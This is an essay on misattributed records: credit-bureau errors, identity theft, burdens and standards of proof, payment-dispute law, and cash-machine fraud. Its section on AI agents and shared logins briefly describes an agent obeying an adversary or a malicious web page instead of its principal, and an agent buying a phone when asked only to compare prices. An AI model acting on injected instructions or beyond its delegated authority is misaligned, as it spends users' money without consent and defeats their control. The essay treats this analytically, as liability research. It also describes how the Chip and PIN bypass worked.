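# Who Bears the Cost of Correcting Errors When Actions Are Misattributed to a Person

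## What it means to attribute an act to the wrong person

Banks, credit bureaus, welfare agencies and online platforms act on records of what people have done, such as borrowing money, making a payment, claiming a benefit or placing an order. A misattribution is a record that assigns to a person an act, a debt or an intention that was not theirs. Correcting one takes time and money, and in the meantime someone goes without a loan, a refund or a good reputation. The law partly determines who that is, and much of the rest depends on the procedures of the record holder, the body that keeps the record and acts on it.

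Rebecca Sheppard, an accountant in Colorado, lost about 85 points from her credit score over a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her ex-husband. Joel Jacobs of ProPublica (2026) reported that she disputed the entry twice with the three big US credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, which compile people's borrowing histories and sell them to lenders. In June 2025 she complained through the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator. All three bureaus replied that they had verified the debt as hers, and none addressed the documents she had supplied to show that it was not. In December she tried again by certified mail and enclosed a letter from the loan's account manager stating that she was not responsible. TransUnion replied with a postcard saying it did not believe the dispute had come from her. She sued all three companies in January 2026.

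By then she had spent most of a year on the error, and she could not qualify to buy the more accessible home she wanted for herself and her disabled father. Her timing was also unlucky, because TransUnion and Experian had sharply cut the share of CFPB complaints they resolve in the consumer's favour. The postcard was a small misattribution in reverse, in which TransUnion credited somebody else with something Sheppard had done.

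### Four ways to get a person wrong

Sheppard's loan was real and so was the borrower, but the bureaus had attached it to the wrong person. Identity theft also attaches real acts to the wrong person, but the thief intends the confusion. Harrell and Thompson (2023) estimated in *Victims of Identity Theft, 2021*, a survey report from the US Bureau of Justice Statistics, that 23.9 million people, 9% of US residents aged 16 or older, had been victims in the preceding 12 months. The error can also occur without a thief. Experian's *Inaccuracies in Reporting* describes the "mixed file", in which a bureau's database unintentionally combines the credit files of two or more people. In all these cases someone else acted, so the person who denies the act can at least hope to find a signature or a delivery address that helps identify who did it.

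Sometimes the act attributed to a person never happened. Suppose a benefits agency's software counts one month's wages twice and wrongly calculates that the claimant was overpaid. The claimant can't point to a thief or another debtor, because there isn't one. They have to challenge a calculation that the agency holds, and may need years-old payslips to show that they weren't overpaid.

In other cases the person did the act but without the alleged intent. For example, a claimant ticks the wrong box by mistake and the agency records it as fraud. Both sides agree that the claimant ticked the box, but they disagree about the claimant's intent, which no log records. Being labelled a fraud also harms the claimant, apart from any repayment. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court noted that some American courts require stronger proof than usual when a civil plaintiff alleges fraud,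 because the defendant could lose their reputation as well as money.

Finally, a delegate may exceed the authority given. An employer sends an office assistant out with the company card to buy printer paper, and the assistant comes back with a laptop. The employer handed over the card and wanted a purchase, but not this one, so "it wasn't me" is half true. Whether the purchase counts as the employer's act depends on the limits of what the employer allowed, which often nobody wrote down. An alibi would completely clear the victim of a thief, but it doesn't help this employer or the claimant with the wrong box.

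### The two errors

A record holder that receives a denial can make two kinds of mistake. It can leave a false attribution in place, or it can accept a false denial, which is a person's claim that they did not do something that they did. Justice John Marshall Harlan explained how the two are linked in his concurrence in *In re Winship*, a 1970 decision of the U.S. Supreme Court. He reasoned that a court can only form a belief about what probably happened, so it will sometimes be mistaken, and that how strong a belief the law requires affects which mistake it makes more often. If criminal courts convicted on a bare balance of probability, they would free fewer guilty people but convict far more innocent ones. The outcome in *Winship* depended on the standard of proof, because the juvenile court judge had acknowledged that he thought it more likely than not that a boy had stolen $112 from a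 pocketbook, but that he was not convinced beyond a reasonable doubt.

Disputes over records work the same way. A bank could refund contested payments only to customers who bring a police report, which would deter many liars. But Harrell and Thompson found that about 7% of identity-theft victims reported the incident to the police, so unless more victims began doing so, the rule would turn away more than nine in ten honest customers. Without the rule, the bank would refund honest customers but also anyone willing to lie over the phone.

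The credit bureaus now face this problem. They told ProPublica that many complaints are illegitimate, including a large volume from credit repair firms, which charge customers to challenge negative entries. Their claim has some support, since the CFPB also complains of submissions from bots and credit repair firms. But the CFPB and a House subcommittee had earlier found that the bureaus' systems for detecting third-party involvement were too broad and dismissed legitimate concerns. Sheppard's postcard appears to have come from such a system, although TransUnion did not respond about her case.

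The trade-off holds only when the amount of evidence is fixed. An employee who reads the account manager's letter and telephones the lender makes both errors less likely. But the employee's time costs money, so disagreements about which error is worse tend to become arguments over who should pay to investigate.

### What correction costs, and who can carry it

Correction cost is the time, documents, fees, and investigation needed to undo a misattribution, plus the losses someone suffers in the meantime. Each of these can fall on more than one party.

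| Part of the cost | The person carries it when | Someone else carries it when |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | they have to spot the entry themselves | the bank or agency watches for oddities and warns them |
| Gathering documents | they must prove that they did not act | the record holder must produce the evidence behind its entry |
| Investigating | they have to hire a lawyer or an expert | the record holder, or the furnisher (the lender or debt collector that supplied the information), pays staff to check |
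| Waiting | they go without the money or the loan until the case closes | the bank gives provisional credit, returning the money while it investigates |
| Repairing copies | they must write to everyone who received the entry | the record holder passes the correction on |
| Lasting harm | nobody compensates them | a court or regulator makes the record holder pay |

Misuse of a person's identity is easier to discover when a bank is already monitoring the account. Harrell and Thompson found that 27% of US victims in 2021 whose trouble involved an existing account learned of it from a financial institution, compared with only 4% of those whose details a thief had used to open a new account or commit some other fraud. Nearly half of the second group heard from another company or agency, and about 6% found out when they had trouble with a loan application, a benefit claim or a tax return. *The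 2026 ITRC Trends in Identity Report* (2026), from the Identity Theft Resource Center, a US non-profit that advises victims, describes callers who felt unsupported by the institutions they had tried first. Many of them still do not know exactly what happened to them.

Most victims who lose money to identity theft get it back. In the 2021 survey, 57% of victims had a direct loss, a figure that includes sums later reimbursed, but only about 12% were out of pocket when interviewed. Nobody reimburses victims for the time they spend clearing up the problems. Those who had resolved everything had spent a mean of four hours and a median of one, while those with problems still open had already spent a mean of nine. Javelin's *2026 Identity Fraud Study* (2026), from a consultancy, reports a higher average of 10.4 hours for 2025, up from 9.5 in 2023, and almost 18 for victims of new-account fraud.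 The two surveys are too different to combine into one trend, but both find that a new account opened in the victim's name takes longer to clear up than the average case. *Estimating the Social Cost of Corporate Data Breaches*, a 2026 paper, objects to the common practice of measuring identity theft by immediate out-of-pocket loss because it leaves out this time.

Victims who lost money are more likely to still be waiting for a resolution. The Identity Theft Resource Center (2026) found that 53% of victims with no financial loss reported a resolution, compared with 9% of those who lost money.

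An error takes more work to correct when it has been copied, as Sheppard discovered with three bureaus that each kept its own file. Correcting a bureau's copy may not be enough if the furnisher keeps sending the same entry. In *Holding credit reporting companies accountable for junk data*, the CFPB defends the rule that bureaus must disclose their sources, arguing that people otherwise cannot find out who is reporting wrong information about them.

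Lasting harm is the hardest part to express in money. In the 2021 survey, 4% of victims who cleared up their problems within a day described severe distress, compared with 20% of those who needed one to three months. Worse thefts probably take longer to fix and also upset people more, so the delay may not be the cause of the distress. The Identity Theft Resource Center's *2025 Consumer Impact Report* (2025) found that 14.4% of victims who had contacted the Center had seriously considered self-harm, as had 67.8% of self-described victims in its general consumer sample. The Center thinks the second group was more likely to be facing the crisis alone, but a gap that wide may be due as much to who ended up in each sample.

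### Burdens, presumptions and standards

Four legal terms describe the outcome of a dispute over a record, and a library book can illustrate all four. The library's computer lists a novel as on loan to a reader who is sure she dropped it through the returns slot.

The **burden of proof** determines who loses if the evidence does not settle the matter. If neither the library nor the reader can show anything decisive, the reader pays for the book only if she bears the burden. The **burden of production** is the duty to put forward some evidence before the other side has to answer. The library meets it by printing out the loan. A **presumption** is a conclusion that people take as true until someone disproves it, for instance that a book is still out if the returns scanner never logged it. This presumption puts the reader at a greater disadvantage than it seems to, because she must show that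 the scanner missed a book, and the library owns the scanner. The **standard of proof** is how sure the person deciding has to be.

Lawyers use "burden of proof" loosely, and Merriam-Webster's *burden of* entries use it for both the duty to produce evidence and the duty to persuade. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005) concerned only the duty to persuade, and it shows that this burden can decide a case. The parents of a boy with learning disabilities wanted a Maryland school district to pay for his private schooling. An administrative judge thought the evidence was close, placed the burden on the parents and ruled for the district. After a federal court moved the burden to the district, the same judge found the evidence evenly balanced and ruled for the parents. The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents because they were the side seeking relief. It added that very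 few cases are so evenly balanced, which suggests that the burden seldom decides the outcome.

American courts use three main standards of proof. "Preponderance of the evidence" means more likely than not. In *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court confirmed it as the default in civil cases, reasoning that it lets both parties share the risk of error about equally. "Clear and convincing evidence" is a higher standard, and criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. It is uncertain how clearly jurors distinguish among these standards; in *Addington*, the Court acknowledged that no study had tested this directly.

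Most misattributions never reach a judge. Disputes decided by a bureau's clerk or through a platform's appeals form still involve a burden and a standard of proof, though usually neither is stated. In Sheppard's dispute, the entry on her file was presumed correct, and a letter from the loan's manager was not enough to overturn that presumption.

### Principals, AI agents and the shared login

A principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The assistant with the company card is an agent in the old sense. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as buying, filing or sending, as well as giving answers. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), such a system differs from the automated accounts that companies have long run in that it chooses its actions while it is running, from inputs its developer never saw, and can delegate to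 other agents. For example, a standing order at a bank pays the same rent every month, while an AI agent told to keep the kitchen stocked decides what to buy, where and when.

A website typically checks a customer's password once, then gives the browser a session token, a string of characters that the browser sends back with every later request. The site records each request under the account the token belongs to. An agent operating the customer's browser sends the same token, so the site logs the agent's order as the customer's. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a paper from the OpenID Foundation, which sets standards for online login, calls this impersonation and notes that agents often work this way without it being visible to the services they use. A shared login provides neither of the two things that *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes: identity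 binding, which establishes who acts on whose behalf, and delegation, which limits the authority given to the agent.

*Artificial Id* (2026) argues that possession of a user's credential is not enough evidence that the user authorised an action. It is also necessary to know which agent acted, what authority the user had given it, and which part of that authority covered the act. Giving the agent its own credential does not fully solve the problem. *AI Identity* (2026) describes an agent that has started to follow an adversary's instructions instead of its principal's. The signature is correct, the model is the right one, and every cryptographic check passes, but the act is still not what the principal wanted.

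A log that does not separate agent from user might record the purchase of a $900 telephone with only an account number and a time. The customer may have bought it, or may have bought it, regretted it and blamed the agent. The agent may have ordered it after being asked only to compare prices, or because a malicious web page instructed it to buy. A thief with the password may also have bought it without using an agent. Because the log entry may be identical in every case, a shop that rejects all claims of misattribution will make some honest customers pay for telephones they never chose, while accepting all such claims would mean refunding people who simply changed their minds.

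## How the burden of proof decides who pays for errors

When a shop cannot tell whether a customer, an agent or a thief ordered a $900 telephone, somebody still has to pay for it. Lawyers and economists have proposed choosing that person by considering who could have prevented the error, who can investigate it most cheaply, how the rule will change people's behaviour and how badly the loss will hurt whoever pays. These criteria often point to different people.

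### Preventing the error

Calabresi and Melamed (1972), in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability*, describe the economic goal of accident law as minimising the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. This suggests placing the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. If nobody knows who that is, they would place it on whoever can most cheaply correct a wrong placement by paying the right party to prevent the accident. For example, a bank that bears the losses from a weak login system can pay a software firm to repair it, whereas thousands of customers who each lose a little would struggle to organise. Calabresi and Melamed also consider who becomes richer or poorer as a result of the choice. They regard leaving a loss where it falls as a decision by the state that in effect gives the injurer a right not to pay.

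In *Guido Calabresi on Torts*, Pardolesi and Tassone trace Calabresi's influence on Italian courts and describe a case from Venice. A girl was severely injured when she fell against the glass wall of a school gym during a class. In 2003 the court found the public authorities liable, reasoning that they could control the risk while the girl could do little except skip the class. The school had started using unbreakable glass only after the accident. The judge added that insurance or higher charges could spread the cost over many people, and that this was much better than leaving it with her.

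In many misattributions, the record holder decides how to match files and check logins, and the person named in the entry may never have heard of the system. Sometimes the named person could have prevented the error, as when a customer writes a PIN on the back of the card. But the party best placed to prevent an error may not be the one who can most easily prove what happened.

### Finding the cheaper evidence

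Hay and Spier (1997), in *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation*, ask how a court can settle a disputed fact at the lowest cost. By "burden of proof" they mean the burden of production. In their model both sides know what the evidence shows. The side with the burden presents it only if it helps, and the other side never needs to present anything. The expected cost of burdening one side is therefore the price of its evidence multiplied by the chance that its story is true. For a disputed record, the record holder should carry the burden when:

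*chance that the person acted × record holder's cost of showing it* < *chance that the person did not act × person's cost of showing that*

The chances depend on what the court already knows. Hay and Spier compare an operation that failed with one in which the surgeon left an instrument inside the patient. Careful surgeons' operations sometimes fail too, so a failure is weak evidence of carelessness. But careful surgeons almost never leave instruments behind, so when one is found, courts can reasonably make the surgeon disprove carelessness. A log entry showing the correct password is more like the failed operation, because a thief who has the password produces the same entry.

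The same reasoning sometimes supports putting the burden of proof on the person. In US tax disputes, the taxpayer generally has to disprove the government's claim, which Hay and Spier attribute to taxpayers' better access to evidence about their own finances. Similarly, a debtor who claims to have paid must prove it, since a receipt is easy to produce.

The model assumes that evidence is cheap enough for anyone who needs it to present it, but this is often untrue when the sum in dispute is small. Someone wrongly billed $250 loses less by paying than by spending $300 to disprove the bill. Hay and Spier recognise a related problem. A defendant who bears the burden of proof will pay something to settle even a baseless claim, so bringing one may be worthwhile for a plaintiff.

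### Proving that one did not act

Someone who has paid can prove it with a receipt. Hay and Spier make the same point about settlements: a defendant can produce a signed release, but a plaintiff would find it far harder to show that no settlement took place. Not ordering something, or not logging in, also produces no document.

One good piece of evidence may be enough to prove that a person did something, but a person who denies it may have to rule out every way they could have done it. Suppose a lender says that a woman applied for a loan online on a certain day. She can show that she was at work all that day, but she might have applied from her phone. Even if her phone shows no sign of the application, she might have borrowed another. An alibi can help someone accused of robbing a bank because the robber had to be in the bank, but an online application can come from anywhere.

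An airline can show that a passenger did not board if it has a reliable list of everyone who did. The woman has no such list of her own actions, but the lender may know which device sent the application and which account received the money. If the account belongs to a stranger, that is strong evidence for her. The lender can look this up far more easily than she can, and she may not even know what to ask for. Hay and Spier note that obtaining the other side's files is expensive because a party who does not know which files matter may have to search them all. What it costs her to disprove the claim therefore depends partly on what the record holder is willing to disclose.

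### Three rules for 100,000 debts

This example uses invented numbers. A record holder attributes a $1,500 debt to each of 100,000 people, and 10% of the attributions are wrong, so 10,000 of those people owe nothing. The record holder can check any attribution for $60, and the check is always accurate.

Under Rule A, the person must disprove the debt, as welfare recipients had to under Australia's Robodebt scheme. Of the 10,000 people wrongly accused, 4,000 (40%) succeed. Each of them spends $300, and the record holder spends $60 checking what they send, for a total cost of 4,000 × $360 = $1.44 million. The other 6,000 each pay the record holder $1,500 they do not owe, a total of $9 million.

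Under Rule B, the record holder checks every attribution before asking for money. The checks cost 100,000 × $60 = $6 million, and the record holder takes no money wrongly.

Under Rule C, anyone can deny the debt on a simple form that takes $10 worth of time, and each denial triggers a check. Eighty percent of the wrongly accused file honest denials (8,000 people), and 10% of the 90,000 who owe the money file false ones (9,000 people). The effort costs $70 per denial, or $1.19 million for all 17,000. The 2,000 wrongly accused people who stay silent lose $3 million in total.

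| | Rule A: the person disproves | Rule B: check everything | Rule C: a denial triggers a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record holder's checks | $0.24m | $6.00m | $1.02m |
| People's own effort | $1.20m | $0 | $0.17m |
| Total effort | $1.44m | $6.00m | $1.19m |
| Money wrongly taken | $9.00m | $0 | $3.00m |
| Record holder's net gain from errors and checks | $8.76m | −$6.00m | $1.98m |

Rule C takes less total effort than Rule A and results in less money being wrongly taken. It uses the person's knowledge that something is wrong but leaves the investigation to the record holder, who can do it for a fifth of what it would cost the person. Rule B doesn't use that knowledge, and checking debts that were correct costs $5.4 million.

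A record holder that keeps the money nevertheless prefers Rule A, which leaves it $6.78 million better off than Rule C. Under Rule A, it receives the $9 million and spends only $240,000 on checks, as the last row of the table shows. Even a credit bureau, which does not collect the debts, would choose Rule A if it considered only its own spending, because it would make 4,000 checks instead of 17,000.

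Rule A also gives the record holder a reason to keep bad records. Each wrong attribution earns it an average of $876, since it has a 60% chance of keeping $1,500 and a 40% chance of paying for a $60 check. Halving the errors would cost it $4.38 million, plus the price of any better software. Under Calabresi's principle, the record holder would instead pay for the errors it could have avoided cheaply.

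With these numbers, Hay and Spier's formula places the burden of proof on the person. The expected cost per case is then 10% of $300, or $30, compared with 90% of $60, or $54, if the record holder has to prove the debt. The burden would shift to the record holder only if more than one attribution in six were wrong. But the formula assumes that all 10,000 wrongly accused people spend the $300. In the example, 6,000 of them do not, and the calculation leaves out the money they lose.

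### Why people give up

In the example, 60% of the wrongly accused would fail to clear themselves, even though spending $300 to save $1,500 is worthwhile for anyone with a better than one-in-five chance of success. Research on welfare programmes suggests some reasons. *Administrative Burden* (Moynihan, Herd and Harvey, 2014) divides the costs of dealing with the state into learning, compliance and psychological costs. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) defines learning costs as those of finding out what exists and what it requires, compliance costs as the time and effort that paperwork takes, and psychological costs as people's emotional responses to the encounter. The $300 covers only finding the old payslips, but a person accused of owing money also has to discover that a dispute is possible and deal with officials who may think they are lying.

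Herd and Moynihan (2018) argue in *Administrative Burden* that these burdens fall most heavily on people with the least money, education and help. Social Security, which covers almost everyone, reaches nearly all eligible Americans, while food assistance for poor households reaches about 65%. Paperwork may not explain the whole gap, since the programmes also differ in payments and stigma. Better evidence comes from an experiment in which helping families complete the US student aid form raised college enrolment by 29% without changing what they were entitled to. Disputing a debt is a different task, but this result makes it plausible that many people would contest a debt if denying it cost $10 but not if disproving it cost $300.

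Nichols and Zeckhauser suggested in 1982 that an onerous process can screen out people who don't really need a benefit. By the same logic, a difficult dispute process might deter liars while honest people persevere. But Moynihan, in *Is economics changing its mind about administrative burdens?*, cites a study in which US disability programmes became worse at reaching the people they were meant for after the government closed field offices, which made applying harder. Moynihan finds this unsurprising, because people with poor health and less education struggle more with burdensome processes. I expect disputes to have a similar problem, since a practised fraudster may be better at filling in forms than an honest person who is ill.

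### What a wrongly taken dollar costs

Rule B costs $4.81 million more in effort than Rule C but prevents the record holder from wrongly taking $3 million. It is therefore better only if each dollar wrongly taken does more than about $1.60 of harm ($4.81 million divided by $3 million).

Whether $1.60 is a lot depends on whether the wrongly taken dollar counts as a loss. An economist interested only in totals might not count it, because the record holder gains what the person loses. To be worthwhile, Rule B would then have to prevent about $2,400 of further damage, such as an eviction or a lost job, for each of the 2,000 people who stay silent under Rule C. If the wrongful taking counts as a full loss, Rule B would have to prevent only about $900 of further damage per person.

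The U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) sets out the test that American courts use to weigh such harms when a government agency takes something away. Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered, and his payments stopped. He could ask for a hearing afterwards and would receive back pay if he won, but the process took more than a year. He argued that the Constitution entitled him to a hearing before his payments stopped.

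The Court weighed three factors: the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure would wrongly deprive someone of it and how much an extra safeguard would help, and the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard. It ruled against Eldridge by six votes to two. The majority thought a hearing would add little because disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on financial need, and the decisions were based mostly on written medical reports.

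In the invented example, the private interest is the $1,500 and the consequences of losing it, the risk is the 10% error rate, and the government's interest is the $60 check. The Court did not say how to convert one factor into another. The $1.60 threshold converts them for one set of numbers, but a judge would still have to estimate the harm.

Justice William Brennan's dissent shows how large this harm can be. According to the oral argument, after the benefits stopped the Eldridges lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the whole family was sleeping in one bed, which back pay would not have undone. For such a family the harm per dollar could easily exceed $1.60, while a wealthy person who waits a month for a $1,500 refund probably suffers much less. This favours a mixed rule, with checks in advance for people who lack the money to wait and Rule C for everyone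 else. The Court had already made a similar distinction in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which required a hearing before an agency cut off welfare.

The estimate of risk was also uncertain. The parties in *Mathews* offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6%. The high figure covered only people who had appealed after an unsuccessful reconsideration, while the low one used all denials of benefits as its base and left out reversals at the reconsideration stage. Neither rate could include people who had wrongly lost their benefits and never appealed. Under Rule A, a record holder would reverse only 4% of its attributions even though 10% were wrong, and its records would seem more accurate as more people gave up.

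### The case for burdening the person

Three good arguments support making the person named in a record disprove it: people know their own affairs, some would lie if denial were easy, and record holders have too many cases to investigate them all.

People's knowledge of their own affairs matters most when nobody else has the information, as with cash earnings, and less for wages. Herd and Moynihan's 2018 book notes that employers and financial organisations already report income to the US tax authority, which could calculate the tax for an estimated 40% of taxpayers and ask them to confirm it. California has piloted such a system, ReadyReturn, since 2005. Users said it saved them time and money, and the state could process its returns much more cheaply than paper ones. Opposition from the maker of TurboTax, a tax-preparation product, helped to stop the idea from spreading. When a stranger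 has acted under someone's name, the victim knows mainly that they did not do it.

The volume argument is stronger when disputing a debt postpones payment. The *Mathews* majority predicted that most people would demand a hearing if their benefits continued until the hearing ended. It had no data on this, but delay does give people a financial reason to dispute. Someone who would otherwise borrow $1,500 on a credit card at 20% a year saves about $25 for every month of delay, which is more than the $10 cost of a denial. If checks took over a year, as Eldridge's hearing would have, even people who were certain to lose would gain by denying the debt. Rule C therefore needs either quick checks or interest on debts that turn out to be correct. The majority also warned that money spent on undeserving recipients may leave less for deserving ones, because welfare budgets are limited.

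False denials are the most serious objection. The table shows how much difference they make in the example by changing only the share of people who owe the money and deny it anyway.

| Share of real debtors who deny | Total effort under Rule C | Harm per wrongly taken dollar at which Rule B becomes better |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.56m | $1.81 |
| 10% | $1.19m | $1.60 |
| 25% | $2.14m | $1.29 |
| 50% | $3.71m | $0.76 |
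| 100% | $6.86m | Rule B is always better |

As lying becomes more common, Rule C loses its advantage over checking everything. A denial also becomes less informative, since 47% of denials are honest when 10% of real debtors deny, but only 15% are when half of them do. Rule A benefits much less from the increase in lying than checking everything does. If wrongly taken money is not counted as harm, Rule A becomes cheaper than Rule C once about 14% of real debtors lie. If each wrongly taken dollar counts as one dollar of harm, Rule C remains better than Rule A even when every debtor lies. Widespread lying is therefore mostly a reason for the record holder to check more, at least while checks are cheap and accurate.

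Real checks sometimes clear liars and sometimes reject honest denials. A false denial costs $10 and could save the liar $1,500, so lying pays on average if the check clears more than one liar in 150. Credit bureaus told Rebecca Sheppard that they had verified a debt that was not hers, and a check that only compares the record with itself would leave all $15 million of wrong debts in place. A fine for false denials would discourage liars, but it would also frighten honest people who doubted that anyone would believe them.

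Kaplow (2012), in *Burden of Proof*, analyses this kind of trade-off for courts. He asks how strong the evidence against someone should be, setting aside who must produce it. Accepting weaker evidence deters more harmful acts, but it also discourages harmless ones that a court might mistake for them. Kaplow compares this to a medical decision, where even if a disease is more likely than not, a sensible doctor considers how much surgery would help a sick patient and hurt a healthy one before operating. By this reasoning, a shop deciding how readily to believe denials should ask how many more customers would lie if it were lenient and how many honest ones would stop buying if it were strict. Kaplow acknowledges that such numbers are hard to obtain.

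His analysis also shows that requiring stronger proof can increase mistaken findings against innocent people. If courts convicted fewer identity thieves, thieves might steal more identities, and every theft starts an investigation that could blame the wrong person.

Who bears the burden may also affect behaviour. Hay and Spier find that it makes no difference to how careful a defendant is, provided that the legal standard of care is efficient, evidence is cheap and both sides know what it shows. Few disputes over records meet those conditions. Sanchirico (2008), in *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, finds instead that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, putting the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentives. A shop would then have to prove that a customer placed an order, and the customer would have to prove that the shop had been careless with its logs.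 The customer's burden is hard to apply, because the customer cannot see the logs unless the shop hands them over.

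## Disputed payments and the bank's duty to prove them

For everyday payments, lawmakers have mostly placed the burden of proof on the party that keeps the records. When an American denies making a debit-card purchase or cash withdrawal, the bank has to show that she authorised it. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 sets this rule, and Regulation E fills in the details. Both also limit her losses based on how quickly she reports the problem, rather than how well she looked after the card.

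### A stolen debit card, step by step

Suppose a thief takes a woman's debit card on 1 January and she notices the same day. The thief spends $100 on 2 January and $600 on 6 January. On 30 January the bank sends a statement showing both payments, and on 10 April the thief spends another $400. In *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, a guide from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Benton (2025) calculates that she could owe $900 if she waited until 11 April to report the theft. Under the same rules, she would have owed less if she had reported it earlier.

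| She tells the bank | The most she can lose | How the limit works |
|---|---|---|
| within two business days of noticing | $50 | she pays for thefts before her call, up to $50 |
| in mid-February | $500 | $50 of the first payment and $450 of the second |
| on 11 April | $900 | the same $500, plus the $400 taken more than 60 days after the statement |

The last kind of loss has no upper limit. But the bank can charge her for the later payments only if it proves that a prompt call would have stopped them. It must also allow extra time to someone who was in hospital or on a long trip. If the thief needed no card or code, for example because the account number was enough, she owes nothing for payments up to 60 days after the statement.

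Carelessness does not raise these limits. The CFPB's official commentary on Regulation E says that a customer's liability stays the same even if she writes her PIN on the card. By Calabresi's reasoning she should perhaps pay more, since she could easily have prevented the theft. The American rule gives up that incentive to be careful, but it avoids a dispute over where she kept her PIN, which either side could rarely settle with evidence. It keeps the incentive to report quickly. The 60-day reporting period is easy to check because it starts with the bank's own statement. The two-day period is harder to check because it starts when she learns of the theft, and often only she knows when that was.

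Her call also starts an investigation. Regulation E gives the bank ten business days to reach a decision. The bank can take 45 days, or 90 for debit-card purchases, foreign payments and new accounts, but only if it gives her provisional credit, normally within the first ten business days. She can spend that money while she waits, although the bank may hold back up to $50. She is guaranteed this timetable only if she complains within 60 days of the statement.

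A bank that rejects a customer's claim must explain why in writing and, if she asks, give her copies of the documents it relied on. McKenzie, who spent several years helping people with bank disputes, considers this right very useful to their advocates in *One Regulation E, Two Very Different Regimes*, because banks that could not assemble the documents sometimes simply paid. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution Procedures and Consumer Liability Limits for Unauthorized Electronic Fund Transfers* adds that a bank that takes back provisional credit must keep honouring her cheques and regular payments for five business days without charging overdraft fees, so that losing a dispute does not immediately cause her rent payment to bounce.

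If she sues, the bank must prove that she authorised the payment. If it can't, it must prove that it met every condition for charging her a share of the loss, including that it had told her about the limits beforehand. GovInfo's *Consumer liability* reproduces the section of the Act that places this burden on the bank. A court can triple her damages if the bank knowingly rejected her claim when the evidence could not reasonably support that decision.

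### Credit cards and the merchant's loss

A stolen credit card exposes its owner to less loss than a stolen debit card. The Truth in Lending Act caps her liability at $50, however late she reports the theft, and the card issuer has to prove that she authorised a payment. She can also withhold the disputed amount during the investigation, so the issuer waits for the money. A thief who uses her debit card takes money from her bank account, and her rent may fall due before any provisional credit arrives.

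In practice she seldom pays even the $50. *The Next AI Frontier*, by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that card networks such as Visa and Mastercard promise cardholders "zero liability" on certain conditions. The issuer refunds the customer and then recovers the money from the merchant's bank, which recovers it from the merchant, unless the merchant can produce enough evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment. This process, called a chargeback, also works for debit cards. If an online shop sends buyers through the issuer's own login check, known as 3-D Secure, the issuer usually bears the loss from a fraud claim.

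The procedure is much quicker than a trial. A typical dispute ends when a bank employee considers it for three minutes and clicks a button. McKenzie, who once worked for the payment processor Stripe, estimates that banks receive more than 100 million complaints a year, compared with about 5 million criminal cases in American courts. If the merchant has disappeared or has no money, the company that processed its card payments bears the loss.

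The bank that decides a chargeback is therefore usually refunding the cardholder with someone else's money, and it wants to keep the cardholder as a customer. According to McKenzie, some banks are notorious for siding with their wealthier cardholders against businesses they have no relationship with, such as a restaurant. This arrangement treats honest victims of theft well, at some cost to merchants. It also means that a bank's decisions in card disputes are a poor guide to how generous it will be when it has to pay the refund itself.

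### Cash machines in New York and Britain

Neither the Act nor Regulation E specifies how much weight a computer log carries as evidence. A New York court faced that question in *Judd v. Citibank* (1980). Dorothy Judd denied making two cash-machine withdrawals totaling $800 and brought a letter from her employer stating that she had been at work at the time. Citibank produced printouts showing that someone had used her card and code, and described its security precautions. The judge believed Judd and would not accept that a credible witness can never meet the burden of proof when a machine's record contradicts her.

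*Why Cryptosystems Fail* (1993), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, reports that American banks had to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was cheating. British banks rarely gave refunds. They insisted that their PIN systems could not be at fault, and told customers who reported "phantom withdrawals" that they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative had used the card. In 1985 a teenage girl in Ashton-under-Lyne pleaded guilty on her lawyers' advice to stealing £40 from her father. It later turned out that the bank had made a clerical error. A Sheffield police sergeant was suspended for almost a year over a withdrawal on a card he had confiscated from a suspect, until his colleagues traced the woman who had used the cash machine next.

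Anderson also describes a fraud that occurred in both countries. The thief stood in the queue, watched a customer type her PIN, picked up the receipt she threw away and copied the account number onto a blank card. In New York, a dismissed cash-machine technician stole more than $80,000 this way before the bank posted many guards in the area and caught him. Several years later, two men used the same method in England. The bank that lost the most in the English case was still printing full account numbers on its receipts, and it stopped only in mid-1992, after Anderson threatened it with television publicity.

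In a later essay, *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001), Anderson added that American banks had suffered much less cash-machine fraud than British, Norwegian and Dutch banks while spending less on security. He thought that banks which could blame their customers had become careless, as Calabresi's principle would predict. The comparison is weak evidence, because the countries also differed in their machines, policing and criminals, and Anderson was advising lawyers for customers in dispute with the banks. I find the receipts more persuasive than the totals. A bank that treats every complaint as a lie learns nothing from them, and these complaints could have alerted the bank to a fault that was cheap to fix.

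Anderson cites an estimate that customers' misrepresentations cost the average US bank about $15,000 a year, which is less than American bankers might have expected.

### A PIN that the card never received

Chip cards gave British banks a stronger case against customers who disputed payments, because a chip is much harder to copy than a magnetic stripe. If the log showed a genuine chip and a correct PIN, the bank could argue that the customer had presumably made the payment or been careless with the card and PIN. In *Job v. Halifax* (2009), Alain Job lost a claim over about £2,100 in cash withdrawals after a county court judge accepted the bank's log, although the bank no longer had the card.

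In 2010, Murdoch, Drimer, Anderson and colleagues showed in *Chip and PIN is Broken* how to buy goods with a stolen card without knowing its PIN. In a normal British shop purchase at the time, the terminal sent the PIN the customer typed to the card's chip, which replied that it was right or wrong. The researchers put a small device between the terminal and the chip that intercepted the PIN and replied "correct" whatever the digits were. The chip never received a PIN, so it proceeded as though the shop were relying on a signature. The terminal recorded that the PIN was correct and printed this on the receipt.

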